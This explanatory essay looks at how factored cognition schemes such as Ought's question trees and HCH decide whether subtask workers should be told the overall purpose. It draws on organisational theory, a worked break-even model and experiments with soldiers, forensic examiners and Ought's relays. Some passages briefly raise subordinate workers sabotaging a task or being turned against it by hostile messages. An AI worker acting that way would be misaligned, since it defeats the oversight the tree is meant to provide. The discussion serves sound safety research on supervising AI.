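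Christiano's distinction protects his case against sabotage, but missing the footnote on page 212 is a failure of competence, which he left for the growing tree to fix. He describes a cooperative worker as one that is honest, follows instructions and volunteers helpful information. The leaf can be honest and follow instructions while knowing only that it has to check a sum, but to volunteer the right information it needs some idea of what would help.

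### Who finds the split?

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues that the weak point of factored cognition is splitting the problem. He bases this largely on working in organisations that were trying to grow. A good split needs interfaces, which are descriptions of each part that let someone do that part without understanding the rest. Production lines and competitive markets have them. Wentworth thinks people are poor at finding new interfaces, and that anyone who could find them reliably would make a lot of money. A plan to supervise AI by splitting questions needs good interfaces almost everywhere, since a single sub-problem that nobody can split may spoil the result.

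He adds that a parent without background knowledge often cannot tell a good answer from a plausible one. Asking another worker to judge does not help, because the parent cannot tell which judges are competent either.

Defenders of HCH replied that it was never meant to be efficient, and that it could spend more than 99 per cent of its effort on checking, with many teams trying different approaches and criticising one another. Its workers would be copies of the same careful person, so they would have none of the rivalries of a real bureaucracy. One critic of Wentworth pointed out that companies routinely achieve things that no individual could, often by dividing the work. Another commenter argued that a hundred rounds of distillation could imitate about 10^30 workers, and that nobody can infer much about an organisation of that size from their experience of offices.

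Wentworth answered that extra effort does not help when nobody knows what to look for. If the tree overlooks an important question, its output will look the same to the person at the root as if the question had not mattered. That person can ask the tree which questions to ask, but cannot tell whether the list it returns is complete.

Both sides have a point about the vaccine tree. Asking how tables can mislead will probably turn up the withdrawals, because statisticians have long known about this problem and a worker only has to recall it. The question would miss a flaw that no statistician has described, but a leaf worker who knew what the panel was deciding might notice it on the page, as the company on Hill 40 could notice the reserve leaving the road. Factored cognition therefore seems to work best when people already understand the usual failures, and worst when the worker on the spot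 is the first to see the trouble. Ought later had relays of programmers work in short turns to see how far splitting could go.

Some replies to Wentworth also weaken the case for small contexts. One defender suggested that the root should forward its question unaltered to many teams instead of splitting it immediately, and that every worker should have a pointer back to the parent's question in case something was ambiguous. Both changes would help, but they would also tell workers the purpose, which Christiano's security argument requires them not to know.

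Wentworth also observed that developers in software companies often solve the wrong problem even when a manager has explained the whole problem without splitting it. This counts against relying on purpose statements, because what a person writes down is only a rough version of what they want. Armies use confirmation briefs for the same reason.

### Where the purpose goes

Someone in a factored cognition tree has to know why the work is being done in order to choose which questions to ask. In Ought's design, mainly the workers who choose the approach know this. They see the problem, turn its purpose into questions, and pass down only the questions. A leaf worker who answers "Who does this table leave out?" serves the panel's purpose because a worker above understood that purpose and worded the question to fit it. If the worker above misunderstood the purpose, the leaf worker cannot tell.

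A pointer to the parent's question would let a leaf worker look up the purpose when it got stuck. Most leaf workers would never open it, and reviewers could see from the record which ones did and take extra care there. The pointer reduces context less for testing against attacks, because a worker who can open it may read anything behind it, and testers have to count all of that material as something the worker might see.

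Workers can also learn about purpose through training. In the discussion under Dai's post, Saunders suggested that a group of AI researchers could spend a long time studying how workers should handle the limited set of questions, then train the workers before the work began. The Army relies on shared training in a similar way. Training adds nothing to each message, but it can cover only general aims, such as keeping the user in control, because the specific jobs don't exist yet when the workers are trained.

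Christiano wanted the wording of the questions to include some of the purpose. In his replies to Dai, he advised that instead of asking "What is the fastest way to make the user some toast?", a worker should ask for the fastest way together with its pros and cons, so that the search for a fast method also considers why someone might object to the result. He thought workers could probably do this for every question in the tree, but was not certain. If the leaf's parent had followed this advice, it would have asked whether the rows on page 212 add up and what a reader of the total ought to know.

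## A worked model of when the purpose is worth passing down

Long before Ought designed its trees of questions, researchers in other fields had studied how much one part of a system needs to know about the rest. Their work helps explain when a worker can work without knowing the overall purpose, and economists' methods for valuing information suggest a way to calculate when the purpose is worth passing down.

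### Parts that can ignore one another

A task splits cleanly when its parts hardly affect one another. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) calls such systems nearly decomposable. Its example is a building with perfect insulation on the outside, well-insulated walls between the rooms, and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, each room evens out within hours, almost regardless of the other rooms, while the whole building takes days. After the first few hours, one thermometer per room is enough to predict how the temperatures will change.

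So each part behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run it depends on the others only in aggregate. This suggests that in a decomposition tree, a worker with a short subtask can ignore the other workers, and one with a long subtask needs only a summary of what they are doing.

Simon thought that nearly decomposable systems were common in nature and in organisations, where departments correspond to rooms, although they are a tiny fraction of the systems one could imagine. His examples from chemistry, economics and office life do not show that hard questions divide in the same way, which Wentworth doubts.

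Simon also showed how much easier a search becomes when each part can be checked separately. Opening a safe with ten dials and a hundred settings on each would take about fifty billion billion attempts by trial and error. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, it takes about five hundred. A sum that anyone can verify works like a click, confirming that the leaf answered its question correctly but not that the parent asked the right one.

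Where to divide a task matters as much as how finely. *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) compares two ways of dividing a program that makes an index. For each line in a list, the program makes one copy beginning with each of the line's words, then prints all the copies in alphabetical order. Most programmers would divide the work by steps, with separate modules to read the lines, make the copies, sort them and print them. All of these modules depend on how the lines are stored in memory, so changing the storage format means changing every module.

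Parnas instead built each module around one design decision and hid that decision from the other modules, an approach he called information hiding. One module stores the lines, and the rest call it whenever they need a character, so a new storage format changes only that module. He also found a fault in his own design. He had specified the order of the copies, which was "more information than necessary" and ruled out a version that produced the copies already in alphabetical order. An instruction that specifies unneeded details can become unsuitable in more ways.

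Information hiding keeps the workings of each module from the others. Parnas did not object to telling every programmer what the index was for, so his argument supports leaving out facts about other parts of the job but has little bearing on whether to pass down the purpose. His evidence was also modest, mainly a program that a good programmer could write in a week or two and an undergraduate class project. He added that a hierarchy and a clean division are independent properties, so arranging workers in a tree does not make their subtasks self-contained.

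### Putting a price on information

Team theory is the branch of economics that studies what each member of a group should know. Jacob Marschak's *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (1955) started with the team because it was a particularly simple form of organisation. Radner (2018) defines a team as decision-makers who share interests and beliefs but control different decisions, which they may base on different information.

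Arrow's *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation* (1982) gives an example in which each manager holds one ingredient of a joint product and cannot see how much the others have. Suppose there are two managers. A finished product takes one unit from each and sells for £1, and either manager can sell a spare unit for 25p. Each manager's stock is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 100 units.

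Arrow proves that the best rule for such managers is a fixed ceiling, where each sends stock up to the ceiling to joint production and sells the rest. With these numbers the ceiling is 50 units, and the team earns £35.42 on average. If each manager knew the other's stock, both would send the smaller of the two amounts, and the team would earn £41.67 on average. The managers should therefore pay at most £6.25 to learn each other's stock.

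The logic applies to organisations of any size. Thomas Marschak (2006), in *Organization Structure*, writes that collecting everyone's information in one place would be wasteful because much of it is not needed. A good design balances better decisions against the cost of gathering and sending the information they require.

Arrow's managers either know the goal or follow a ceiling calculated by someone who does. Team theory thus weighs the benefit of communicating facts about the situation against the resources it takes, but takes the purpose for granted. Communicating the purpose also has a benefit and uses resources, so it can be weighed in the same way.

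### The break-even point

The model below is original to this reference, and its values are invented. Simon also used invented numbers in his parable of two watchmakers. One builds his watches from stable subassemblies, so he loses little work when the phone interrupts him, and he finishes a watch about four thousand times as fast as his rival. Simon did not take that figure seriously when he applied the parable to evolution, but he thought the lesson was clear. The model's thresholds deserve the same caution.

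A leaf receives one instruction, and four quantities decide how it fares:

- *q* is the chance that the instruction does not fit the situation.
- *e* is the chance that the leaf gets a fitting instruction wrong.
- *d* is the extra chance of error, when the instruction fits, that comes from knowing the purpose. The leaf may be distracted by it, or biased as in the reading of "n.r.".
- *r* is the chance that a leaf that knows the purpose repairs a misfit.

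An isolated leaf knows only its instruction, so it succeeds only if the instruction fits and it makes no mistake:

(1 − q)(1 − e)

A leaf that knows the purpose does slightly worse on fitting instructions but rescues some of the others:

(1 − q)(1 − e − d) + qr

Subtracting one from the other removes *e*, so the leaf's ordinary error rate does not affect the choice. Telling the leaf the purpose pays when

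qr > (1 − q)d, which is the same as q > d / (r + d).

If *r* is 0.5 and *d* is 0.02, the threshold is about 3.8 per cent, or one misfit in 26 instructions. Suppose *e* is 0.05 and a parent sends out a thousand subtasks. If 10 per cent of the instructions do not fit, isolated leaves succeed on 855 subtasks and leaves that know the purpose succeed on 887. If only 1 per cent do not fit, the figures are about 941 and 926, so the parent does better to leave the purpose out.

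The threshold is low because a repair saves a whole subtask, while distraction loses only a fraction of one on average. It rises to about 9 per cent if knowing the purpose causes errors in 5 per cent of the subtasks whose instructions fit, instead of 2, or if the leaf can repair only one misfit in five. If knowing the purpose makes the leaf more accurate even when the instruction fits, *d* is negative and telling it the purpose always helps. If the rule about who counts in the vaccine trial is on page 31, the leaf on page 212 cannot repair the gap, however much it knows about the panel. Then *r* is zero and telling it the purpose never helps, unless the leaf asks for the missing rule.

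Simon's distinction between the short and the long run suggests that *q* grows with the length of a subtask. Suppose each hour of work brings a 0.5 per cent chance that something elsewhere makes the instruction obsolete. A worker on a fifteen-minute subtask then faces a misfit rate of about 0.1 per cent from this source, far below the threshold. The rate passes the threshold after nearly eight hours, so a worker with a full day's subtask should know the purpose even if one with a fifteen-minute subtask should not.

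The same test applies to each further level of purpose. Suppose a company has a 10 per cent chance of finding that its own instruction has failed, a 5 per cent chance of seeing that the battalion's plan has failed, and a 1 per cent chance of seeing that the brigade's has. If each extra level loses the same 2 per cent to distraction and gives the same chance of repair, the company should know the battalion's purpose and the brigade's but not the division's. This matches the Army's rule of two levels up only because the chances were chosen to match it. With a 3 per cent chance of seeing the battalion's plan fail, the company should know only the battalion's purpose.

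### Returning the subtask to the parent

The isolated leaf in this comparison can only carry on or fail. In practice it may escalate. Let *c* be the chance that the isolated leaf notices a misfit, and *s* the chance that the parent then puts it right. Escalation adds *qcs* to the isolated leaf's success, so telling pays only when

q(r − cs) > (1 − q)d.

If the leaf notices six misfits in ten and its parent fixes nine in ten of those, *cs* is 0.54. This is more than the 0.5 chance that a leaf that knows the purpose makes the repair itself, so escalation wins at every value of *q*. The result depends heavily on the other two quantities:

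| | *c* | *s* | Telling pays when *q* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf often notices, parent available | 0.6 | 0.9 | never |
| Leaf seldom notices, parent available | 0.2 | 0.9 | about 5.9% |
| Parent out of reach | any | 0 | about 3.8% |

Escalation also has drawbacks that these figures omit. Suppose a parent has ten leaves, 5 per cent of its instructions do not fit, and leaves raise false alarms on 5 per cent of those that do. With *c* at 0.6, the parent can expect 0.3 useful reports and nearly 0.5 false ones per batch. A parent that learns most reports are mistaken may stop reading them carefully, which would lower *s*.

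### Battlefields and computations

The Army and the designers of factored cognition may both be giving good advice, but for different values of these quantities. On a battlefield *q* is high because the enemy is trying to make the plan fail, and *s* can drop to zero when the radio fails or an opportunity would pass before an answer arrives. In assuming that no plan foresees everything, the Army is in effect assuming that *q* is well above the threshold.

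Groves and Radner's *Allocation of Resources in a Team* (1972) drew attention to the same problem in economics. The usual analysis assumes that people finish exchanging messages before anyone acts, which guarantees enough information for the best decision. Groves and Radner used team theory to study cases where people have to decide sooner.

A computation can usually wait while a leaf asks its parent for clarification. The pages of the vaccine report do not change while a leaf reads them, and a parent who writes careful questions can push *q* close to zero. Under those conditions, passing down the purpose would add little but distraction. But factored cognition depends on parents being that careful. If Wentworth is right that people rarely find good ways to split new problems, many questions in the tree will not fit, and *q* may be as high for a tree of researchers as for an infantry brigade.

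### Noticing the misfit

The case for escalation assumes that an isolated leaf can tell when its instruction has failed. If page 212 is missing or the table has no total, the leaf can see that the question cannot be answered without knowing about the panel, so *c* is close to one. But the leaf on page 212 can correctly answer "yes" and has no reason to report anything. Its instruction fails only in relation to a purpose it was not given, so *c* is close to zero. The threshold is then 3.8 per cent again, even if the parent can reply within a second.

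Knowing the purpose can therefore be useful for escalation itself. If a leaf that knows the purpose notices eight misfits in ten and always reports them instead of attempting a repair, it saves 72 per cent of the misfits when *s* is 0.9. An isolated leaf that notices six in ten saves 54 per cent. Telling the leaf the purpose is now worthwhile when *q* exceeds 10 per cent, so the earlier result that escalation is better at every *q* no longer holds. If the isolated leaf notices only two in ten, the threshold drops to about 3.6 per cent. An army uses roughly this arrangement when it tells a unit its purpose during a river crossing but allows it little freedom to depart from the plan.

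A parent can tell the leaf what kinds of misfit to report without passing down the general purpose, for example "say if the table leaves anyone out". This raises *c* for misfits the parent can foresee but doesn't help the leaf with others.

### The cost to checkers

So far the model has counted only the downside of telling for the leaf. Someone also has to check the answers, and fuller ones take longer. Let *k* be the extra checking per subtask, as a share of the value of a correct answer. Telling is then worthwhile when qr > (1 − q)d + k. If a correct answer is worth 100 minutes of checkers' time and each fuller answer takes one extra minute to check, *k* is 0.01 and the threshold rises from 3.8 to about 5.8 per cent. With five extra minutes it is about 13.5 per cent.

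This extra reading takes either more people or more time. Radner's *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing* (1993) treats managers as processors of limited capacity and measures an organisation's efficiency by how many managers it needs and how long it takes to turn information into a decision. If a tree has too few checkers, either everyone waits or some answers go unchecked.

Checkers also make mistakes. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) examines how organisations trade the error of rejecting good projects against the error of accepting bad ones, and the gains from fuller evaluation against its cost. The same problem arises when a checker reviews a leaf's fuller answer. If the checker does not understand why the leaf mentioned withdrawals, they may strike out the only useful sentence in its reply.

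Escalation adds work mainly for the subtasks that leaves report. In the ten-leaf example, fewer than one subtask in twelve produces a report, even counting false alarms, whereas telling every leaf the purpose can make every answer longer.

### When the purpose is wrong

A wrong statement of purpose affects every leaf that reads it. Suppose the statement has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, and a wrong statement makes every leaf fail. With *e* at 0.05 and the other original values, the threshold for telling leaves the purpose rises from 3.8 to about 5.6 per cent. The 1 per cent covers only cases where the statement is worse than the instructions, because a root that has misunderstood the panel will ask the wrong questions whether or not it states the purpose.

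A wrong statement also removes the benefit of asking three leaves the same question, because all three share its error and the majority is wrong as often as the statement is. If the statement is wrong 1 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong more than thirty times as often as it would be if each leaf made independent errors at that rate. The leaves also agree with each other, so there is no disagreement to prompt a second look.

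When a job needs every leaf to be right, shared errors do less harm than independent ones. If each of a hundred leaves has an independent 1 per cent chance of error, about 37 jobs in a hundred are free of error. If the only source of error is a shared statement with a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, 99 are. Sharing one statement is therefore most dangerous in trees that use repeated answers as a safeguard, as Christiano's reliability amplification does. A confirmation brief reduces the danger by catching leaves that have misread a good statement, but it cannot correct a bad statement that every leaf has read accurately.

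### What the model leaves out

The model treats one subtask at a time and counts all failures as equally bad. In a real tree, a wrong answer that looks right usually does more harm than a reported failure, because the parent builds on it. A successful repair in one subtask can also cause a misfit in another. For example, a company that leaves Hill 40 for a good reason may open the road to another enemy column.

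The four quantities are not really independent either. A parent that plans to tell its leaves the purpose may write their instructions less carefully, which raises *q*. It could instead use the time it would spend explaining the purpose to write a better question. How much a leaf gains or loses from a longer context depends on the worker, and for AI subagents this can be measured only by experiment.

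The model's largest omission is that leaves may not want the tree to succeed. Team theory also assumes, by definition, that they do. Groves, writing alone, pointed out that employees far down a large organisation may pursue aims quite different from its own, especially when its leaders know too little to monitor them. If such a worker knew the purpose, it might also know which answer would do the most damage. The model also omits Christiano's concern about messages that turn a worker against its task. A single successful attack could do far more harm than a 2 per cent loss of accuracy, and a designer who took that risk seriously would set the threshold much higher.

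## Experiments with people who were or were not told the purpose

The break-even model depends partly on how often people who know the purpose correct an instruction that no longer fits, and how often knowing the purpose causes them to make an error. Few researchers have tried to measure either rate. The closest evidence comes from army battalions, fingerprint laboratories and a few experiments that Ought ran between 2018 and 2020.

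### Company commanders in a changed situation

*Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems* (Shattuck and Woods, 2000) groups armies with air traffic control and nuclear power plant control rooms as settings where people on the spot have to adapt a distant supervisor's plan to events it did not cover. Lawrence Shattuck, then a U.S. Army officer, tested how well company commanders do this in four active-duty battalions: two armoured, one mechanised infantry and one cavalry.

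He gave each battalion commander a brigade order to defend a sector and prepare to counterattack. The battalion commander and his staff had a week to write their own order, including a statement of intent. Four company commanders in each battalion then had another week to write theirs and briefed them back to the battalion commander. They thought the exercise was practice in writing orders.

Each battalion then received two situation reports. In one, the company was blocked from completing its task but could still achieve what the battalion commander wanted. In the other, the company had finished its task easily and had to decide what to do next. The battalion's intent statement contained enough information to guide the company in both cases. Each battalion commander described what he expected his companies to do, and each company commander separately described what he would do. The battalion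 commander then judged whether the descriptions matched.

This produced 32 decisions, of which the battalion commanders accepted 17, or 53 per cent. Shattuck's stricter count excluded six of the 17. In three, the company commander had misinterpreted the information and reached the expected decision by coincidence. In the other three, the battalion commander had accepted a decision substantially different from their own because the company commander was thinking along the right lines. That left 11 matches, or 34 per cent.

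Removing the lucky decisions makes sense in a study of communication. Removing the other three is harder to justify, since the Army gives subordinates the intent so that they can choose methods their commander did not think of. Keeping those three gives 14 matches, or 44 per cent. All these figures are uncertain because the 32 decisions came from only sixteen people. Even if the decisions were all independent, a measured rate of 34 per cent would be compatible with a true rate from about 20 to 52 per cent.

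All sixteen company commanders had the intent statement, so nobody knows how many would have made the same decisions knowing only their task. In the break-even model, a 34 per cent chance of repair raises the threshold for telling workers the purpose from 3.8 to about 5.5 per cent. The model assumes that an isolated worker repairs nothing, but a trained officer could probably guess right sometimes. If company commanders would have matched one time in five without the intent statement, the statement added only 14 percentage points, and the threshold is about 12 per cent.

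The company commanders who matched began by working out where friendly and enemy forces were, referred to the battalion's intent and procedures, and said they would have to coordinate with neighbouring units before acting. Those who did not match generally did not mention or use the intent, although they had received it.

Their other mistakes varied. One commander wanted to reposition his company without enough time, and the enemy would have caught it from the side as it moved. A few would not act without more information. Some failed to take into account reports they had on enemy units. Others kept to their assigned mission after an event elsewhere on the battlefield had endangered the whole operation. In some cases the two commanders disagreed about what a doctrinal term such as "delay" meant. A better statement of purpose might have helped the officers who kept to their mission, but it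 would have done little for the one who misjudged how long a move takes.

The company commanders had worked for their battalion commanders for between one week and 21 months, and those who had worked for them longer did not match noticeably more often. This fits poorly with the Army's view that commanders and subordinates build shared understanding over time, but sixteen officers are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

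Some of the difficulty comes from the people who write the statements. Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies decision-making, collected 97 intent statements and found that they ran from 21 to 484 words. A brigade commander at the Army's National Training Center took pride in his clear statements, yet one of them consisted mostly of instructions to each unit about where to go and what to destroy. Later in the exercise, a battalion commander asked him what his mission was. The brigade commander answered, with some irritation, that another task force would not get through unless the battalion got its job right. This told the battalion commander in one sentence what his task was for, and Shattuck thought it was arguably the better statement of intent.

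Shattuck noted that Army schools gave officers practice in writing intent but almost none in interpreting it. He proposed that units use his experiment as training. An executive officer, the commander's deputy, would write three to five situation reports in which the task had failed or succeeded unexpectedly but the intent still applied. The commander and each subordinate would be filmed separately as they reasoned aloud about the reports, and would then watch the recordings together to see where their reasoning differed.

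This is a tougher check than a backbrief. Shattuck's company commanders had all briefed their orders back, yet by his stricter count two-thirds of their later decisions did not match what the battalion commander wanted. A parent in a decomposition tree could test a worker the same way by describing a hypothetical misfit and asking how the worker would handle it.

### Training teams to understand their leader

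Fourteen years later, a team from the Army's research institute for behavioural science and Aptima, a research company, tried something close to Shattuck's proposal. *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion* (Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani, 2014) distinguishes explicit intent, the wording of the commander's statement, from implicit intent, the expectations and limits the commander leaves unsaid. Two commanders could issue identical statements and want different things. Soldiers usually learn a commander's implicit intent by making mistakes on the job.

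They designed a folding card that fits in a cargo pocket. A leader uses it to sketch a scenario, asks the team a series of "what if" questions, and discusses why each answer does or doesn't fit what he wants. The scenarios don't have to be about combat. In one sample scenario, a soldier on leave has seen a comrade's wife flirting with several men in a bar and asks his leader whether to tell the comrade.

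The trial involved 166 soldiers in 49 teams. Some teams were made up of soldiers from the same unit, and others of captains on a course whom the researchers grouped at random, with one playing the company commander. After about 25 minutes learning to use the card, the soldiers filled in questionnaires before and after discussing two scenarios for 45 to 75 minutes. Team cohesion and the agreement between subordinates' answers and their leader's both rose by a statistically significant amount. Seventy per cent of participants said they had learned something about their leader's intent.

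The study had no comparison group, so some of the rise may come from answering the same questions twice, or from an hour's conversation on any subject, which would probably make strangers who have just met feel more like a team. Orvis and colleagues created the measure of agreement for this study, and it compared answers on a five-point scale. They did not put anyone in a changed situation and compare decisions, as Shattuck had, so the discussion may bring a team's opinions closer to the leader's without improving what the team does when an order stops making sense. Average scores for satisfaction, usefulness and learning were between 3.5 and 3.7 out of 5, which the researchers described as positive but tending to neutral. They noticed that the leaders varied a good deal in how well they ran the discussion.

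### Fingerprint examiners who knew the case

Unlike a company commander, a fingerprint examiner only has to say whether two prints came from the same finger, and the details of the crime don't change the answer. Itiel Dror, a cognitive neuroscientist, has spent two decades studying how knowing those details affects examiners.

Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) tested five fingerprint examiners, with an average of 17 years' experience, who had each declared a pair of prints a match in real casework about five years earlier. A colleague gave each of them their own pair again without saying they had judged it before. He claimed that these were the prints the FBI had used to wrongly link Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, to the 2004 Madrid train bombings. He asked them to ignore this and judge only the prints. Only one examiner repeated the original verdict. Three said that the prints did not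 match, and one said there was too little information to decide.

Five people is a very small sample, and the false story was extreme because it gave the examiners the answer. In a follow-up with milder stories, Dror and Charlton gave six examiners eight pairs each from their own past cases. Some pairs came with a detail, such as that the suspect had confessed or had been in police custody at the time of the crime. Six of the 48 judgements differed from the examiner's earlier one. Two of those six were on pairs with no story, so examiners also contradict themselves without prompting, and the other four are too few to distinguish clearly from this ordinary inconsistency.

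Dror and Hampikian (2011) studied a rape case in which a DNA sample contained material from several people. The original analysts knew that one of the accused had testified against the others, and concluded that they could not exclude a particular suspect. Dror and Hampikian gave the same data to 17 analysts at another laboratory who knew nothing about the case. One agreed with the original conclusion, four called the data inconclusive and twelve excluded the suspect. However, the two laboratories may have differed in more than what their analysts knew.

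Other researchers have not found the effect, or have found that it works differently. Hall and Player (2008) gave 70 fingerprint examiners at London's Metropolitan Police a poor-quality print from a banknote. Half read that the case was a forgery and half that it was a murder. More of the murder group said that the report had affected them, but the two groups reached much the same conclusions. Dror objected to the design, partly because the examiners knew they were in an experiment, whereas those in his own study had believed they were doing ordinary work. Kerstholt and colleagues, in the Netherlands, found that suggestive information had no effect on experts comparing shoeprints or bullets.

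Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009) told some examiners what a previous examiner had supposedly decided. Unexpectedly, those examiners became more cautious, giving fewer definite answers and making fewer errors than examiners who were told nothing. Novices, however, tended to follow the suggestion.

A 2019 review by Cooper and Meterko counted eleven studies of whether information about the suspect or the crime changes examiners' conclusions, and nine found that it did. This is fair support for some effect, though its size is uncertain and probably depends on how ambiguous the evidence is. When two prints clearly agree, such information is unlikely to change the conclusion much.

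These experiments are weaker evidence about purpose than they first appear. An examiner who is told "the suspect has confessed" learns another investigator's finding, which bears on the question the examiner has to answer. That finding is part of the situation, not the reason anyone wants the prints compared. In the vaccine tree, the equivalent would be telling the leaf on page 212 that thirty other leaves had found their tables in order. Hall and Player's study came closest to varying the purpose alone, because its story changed how much the answer mattered without suggesting what the answer was. They found no effect on decisions.

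### Evidence first, story later

Forensic scientists have nevertheless changed their procedures in response, controlling when examiners see information rather than withholding all of it. Dror and six colleagues described this method, called linear sequential unmasking, in 2015. The examiner first studies the print from the crime scene, marks the features that seem reliable and records how confident she is in each. She then sees the suspect's print. After that she may make limited revisions to her notes, and the record shows what she changed and when.

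The order in which an examiner sees the prints matters because a blurred print can be read in more than one way. An examiner who sees the suspect's print first may find the same features in the blurred one and then count them as evidence of a match. If she commits to a reading of the blurred print before seeing the suspect's, others can notice a later change and ask about it.

The original procedure suits only comparisons between two items. In 2021 Dror and Kukucka extended it to other forensic work, including crime scenes, where investigators cannot avoid learning something about the case. They advised examiners to start with the raw evidence, then take in other information in an order based on how objective, relevant, and potentially biasing it is. In 2015 the U.S. National Commission on Forensic Science had similarly asked examiners to rely only on information relevant to their task. This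 includes the kind of surface a print came from, because surfaces distort prints, but not a confession.

Most of the support for unmasking comes from experiments that demonstrate the bias. Few studies have directly tested whether the procedure reduces errors in working laboratories. But its logic applies easily to the vaccine trial. The leaf would first record that the rows add up and that "n.r." is unclear. It would then learn that the panel is judging safety, and could add that the table leaves out people who withdrew. If the parent later found "n.r." changed to "not related", it would know that the change came after the leaf had learned the purpose.

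### Ten minutes each

Ought had the opposite worry. Its designs assumed that people could do difficult work in small pieces with little context, and that assumption needed testing.

From September to November 2018, Ben Goldhaber and colleagues at Ought ran a relay in which programmers worked on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that need both some insight and a working program. A typical problem asks how many ways a hundred can be written as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Each player worked for ten minutes in a shared document and a code editor, then handed both to someone who had never seen the problem. The relay ended when a player found the right answer, which the website could confirm.

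Each problem would have taken one of these players 20 to 90 minutes alone. The 103 volunteers put 48 hours into 40 problems and solved four. That averages 72 minutes per problem, enough for a single person to finish many of them, but the work was spread unevenly, and fifteen problems reached five players or fewer. Goldhaber's team did not have people solve the same problems alone. They concluded only that relays of inexperienced players are probably less efficient than the usual way of working, and that practice might narrow the gap.

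The longest chain involved 41 players and nearly seven hours of work, and still failed. One line of the program handled the first digit of a number incorrectly, and no player fixed it. Finding the error required understanding both the problem and a long piece of code, and ten minutes was too short for that. Elsewhere, the shared notes became so messy that players spent whole turns tidying them. On another problem, 13 attempts brought the answer to within a hundred-millionth of the correct value, but the website still marked it wrong.

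One player described opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and spending the whole turn reading it. The turns that went well began with a specific request. On a problem about prime numbers, for example, earlier players had worked out that they needed a fast test of whether a number is prime, which anyone could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest. This is a self-contained subtask in Ought's sense, but someone who understood the whole problem had to identify it first.

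Each programmer in the relay could read the original problem at the top of the document, but lacked the time to absorb it along with everything their predecessors had done. The relay is therefore evidence about short turns and poor handovers, not about withholding the purpose. It also gave players the whole history by default, so their failures resemble those of an AI subagent given too much irrelevant material as much as those of a worker given too little information.

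Goldhaber thought the results didn't show much about the larger question, because the puzzles, the mix of players or the software could each explain why they were poor. He did advise that software for such systems should let a worker hide details the next person doesn't need, and that whoever splits off a piece of work should first decide what that piece will return.

Wentworth treated the relay's failure as something anybody with experience of organisations would have expected. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who is more hopeful about splitting problems, replied that he had expected it too, and quoted a prediction he had written before anyone played. He had guessed that the relay would take more than fifty times as long as one person on a harder puzzle. He thought a 45-minute problem would be more manageable, and later said he would have been much more optimistic with half an hour per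 player.

Shah did not think the result was evidence against trees of AI workers. One of his reasons was that people need training to follow an elaborate method for dividing work and writing notes, and the effort grows with the number of people. When every worker is a copy of the same model, the designers have to develop the method only once. Most of Ought's 103 players worked on only a few problems, so they had little chance to develop a shared method. Wentworth accepted this argument, but added that if so much depends on it, testing it on people should be a high priority.

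### Judging an argument one step at a time

In 2019 Ought moved to software that let people split a question into a tree of subquestions and showed each person only one node. Owain Evans, a board member who worked on the experiments, wrote when announcing the results that the experiments involved no machine learning. The goal was to learn whether iterated amplification, debate (in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge) and similar proposals could work.

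Ought (2020) tested whether people who each see one step of an argument can together tell a sound argument from an unsound one. A staff member read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either at least 90 per cent likely to be true or at least 90 per cent likely to be false. One such claim was "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The staff member then built the best case for the claim, with a few subclaims and a short quotation supporting each. Another staff member chose quotations from the review to rebut each step.

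Judges who had not read the review then rated single steps. Some saw a subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true. Others saw the main claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely the main claim was to be true if all the subclaims were. At least four judges rated each step, and Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed.

Judges who saw only the main claim were guessing, and picked the right answer for 20 of 51 claims. With a two-level argument, the combined judgements classified 34 of 49 claims correctly (69 per cent), accepting one false claim but rejecting 14 of the 24 true ones. With a one-level argument, which contained just the main claim and some quotations, they classified 33 of 51 correctly (65 per cent). Ought could not say whether the difference between the one-level and two-level results was real.

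Ought chose the settings behind these figures after seeing the data. The settings determined which of several people's ratings of a step to use and how high that rating had to be. The best settings for the two-level arguments used roughly the lowest rating of each step and required it to exceed 23 per cent. A single very sceptical judge could therefore cause a claim to be rejected, and each claim had to pass about 32 judgements. Other settings gave 67, 59 and 55 per cent. Rejecting every claim would have scored 51 per cent, and tuning the settings in the same way raised even the uninformed guesses to 55. The judges did learn something from the steps, but much less than the 69 per cent figure suggests. Ought called the method "brittle" in its current form.

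Most of the variation came from the judges, who disagreed widely about the same step. They also tended to believe what they read, and gave most false claims average ratings above 50 per cent. Ought looked more closely at the nine false claims that passed under a middling setting. In eight of them, judges had failed to notice that part of the claim had no evidence behind it. One claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spreading, but the steps did not reveal that he was excited about its artistic treatment of history.

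Another false claim described a film's characters as high-school activists. In the quoted passages, the reviewer called them "rich kids" and "brats", which fits teenagers, and only the rest of the review made clear that they were immature adults. The person writing the rebuttal could quote at most 200 characters, and no passage that short would correct the impression. Half of the twelve wrongly rejected true claims had the reverse problem, in that short quotations could not show they were true. For example, a reviewer may praise a film over two paragraphs without saying in any one sentence that it is good.

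These judges already knew which claim they were testing, so a statement of purpose would not have helped the ones who misread "kids". They needed other parts of the review, just as a leaf needs page 31 when the rule about who counts is there. For the argument about the Chinese ban, however, everything needed to spot the gap was on the judge's screen, and a judge who knew that unsupported leaps were the main danger might have looked for one. Ought planned to give judges better instructions and to let rebuttals state an objection in plain words, but had not tried either when it published.

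Accepting a claim only if every step passes also makes larger trees harder to judge correctly. The two-level arguments had 4.2 steps on average. If judges passed each sound step nine times in ten, independently, they would accept about 64 per cent of sound arguments. With fifty steps, they would accept fewer than one in a hundred. To accept nine in ten sound arguments of that size, they would have to pass each sound step about 99.8 per cent of the time. Ought hoped that accuracy would improve with depth, because each step in a deeper tree could be simpler, but the steps would have to be very simple for judges to be that accurate.

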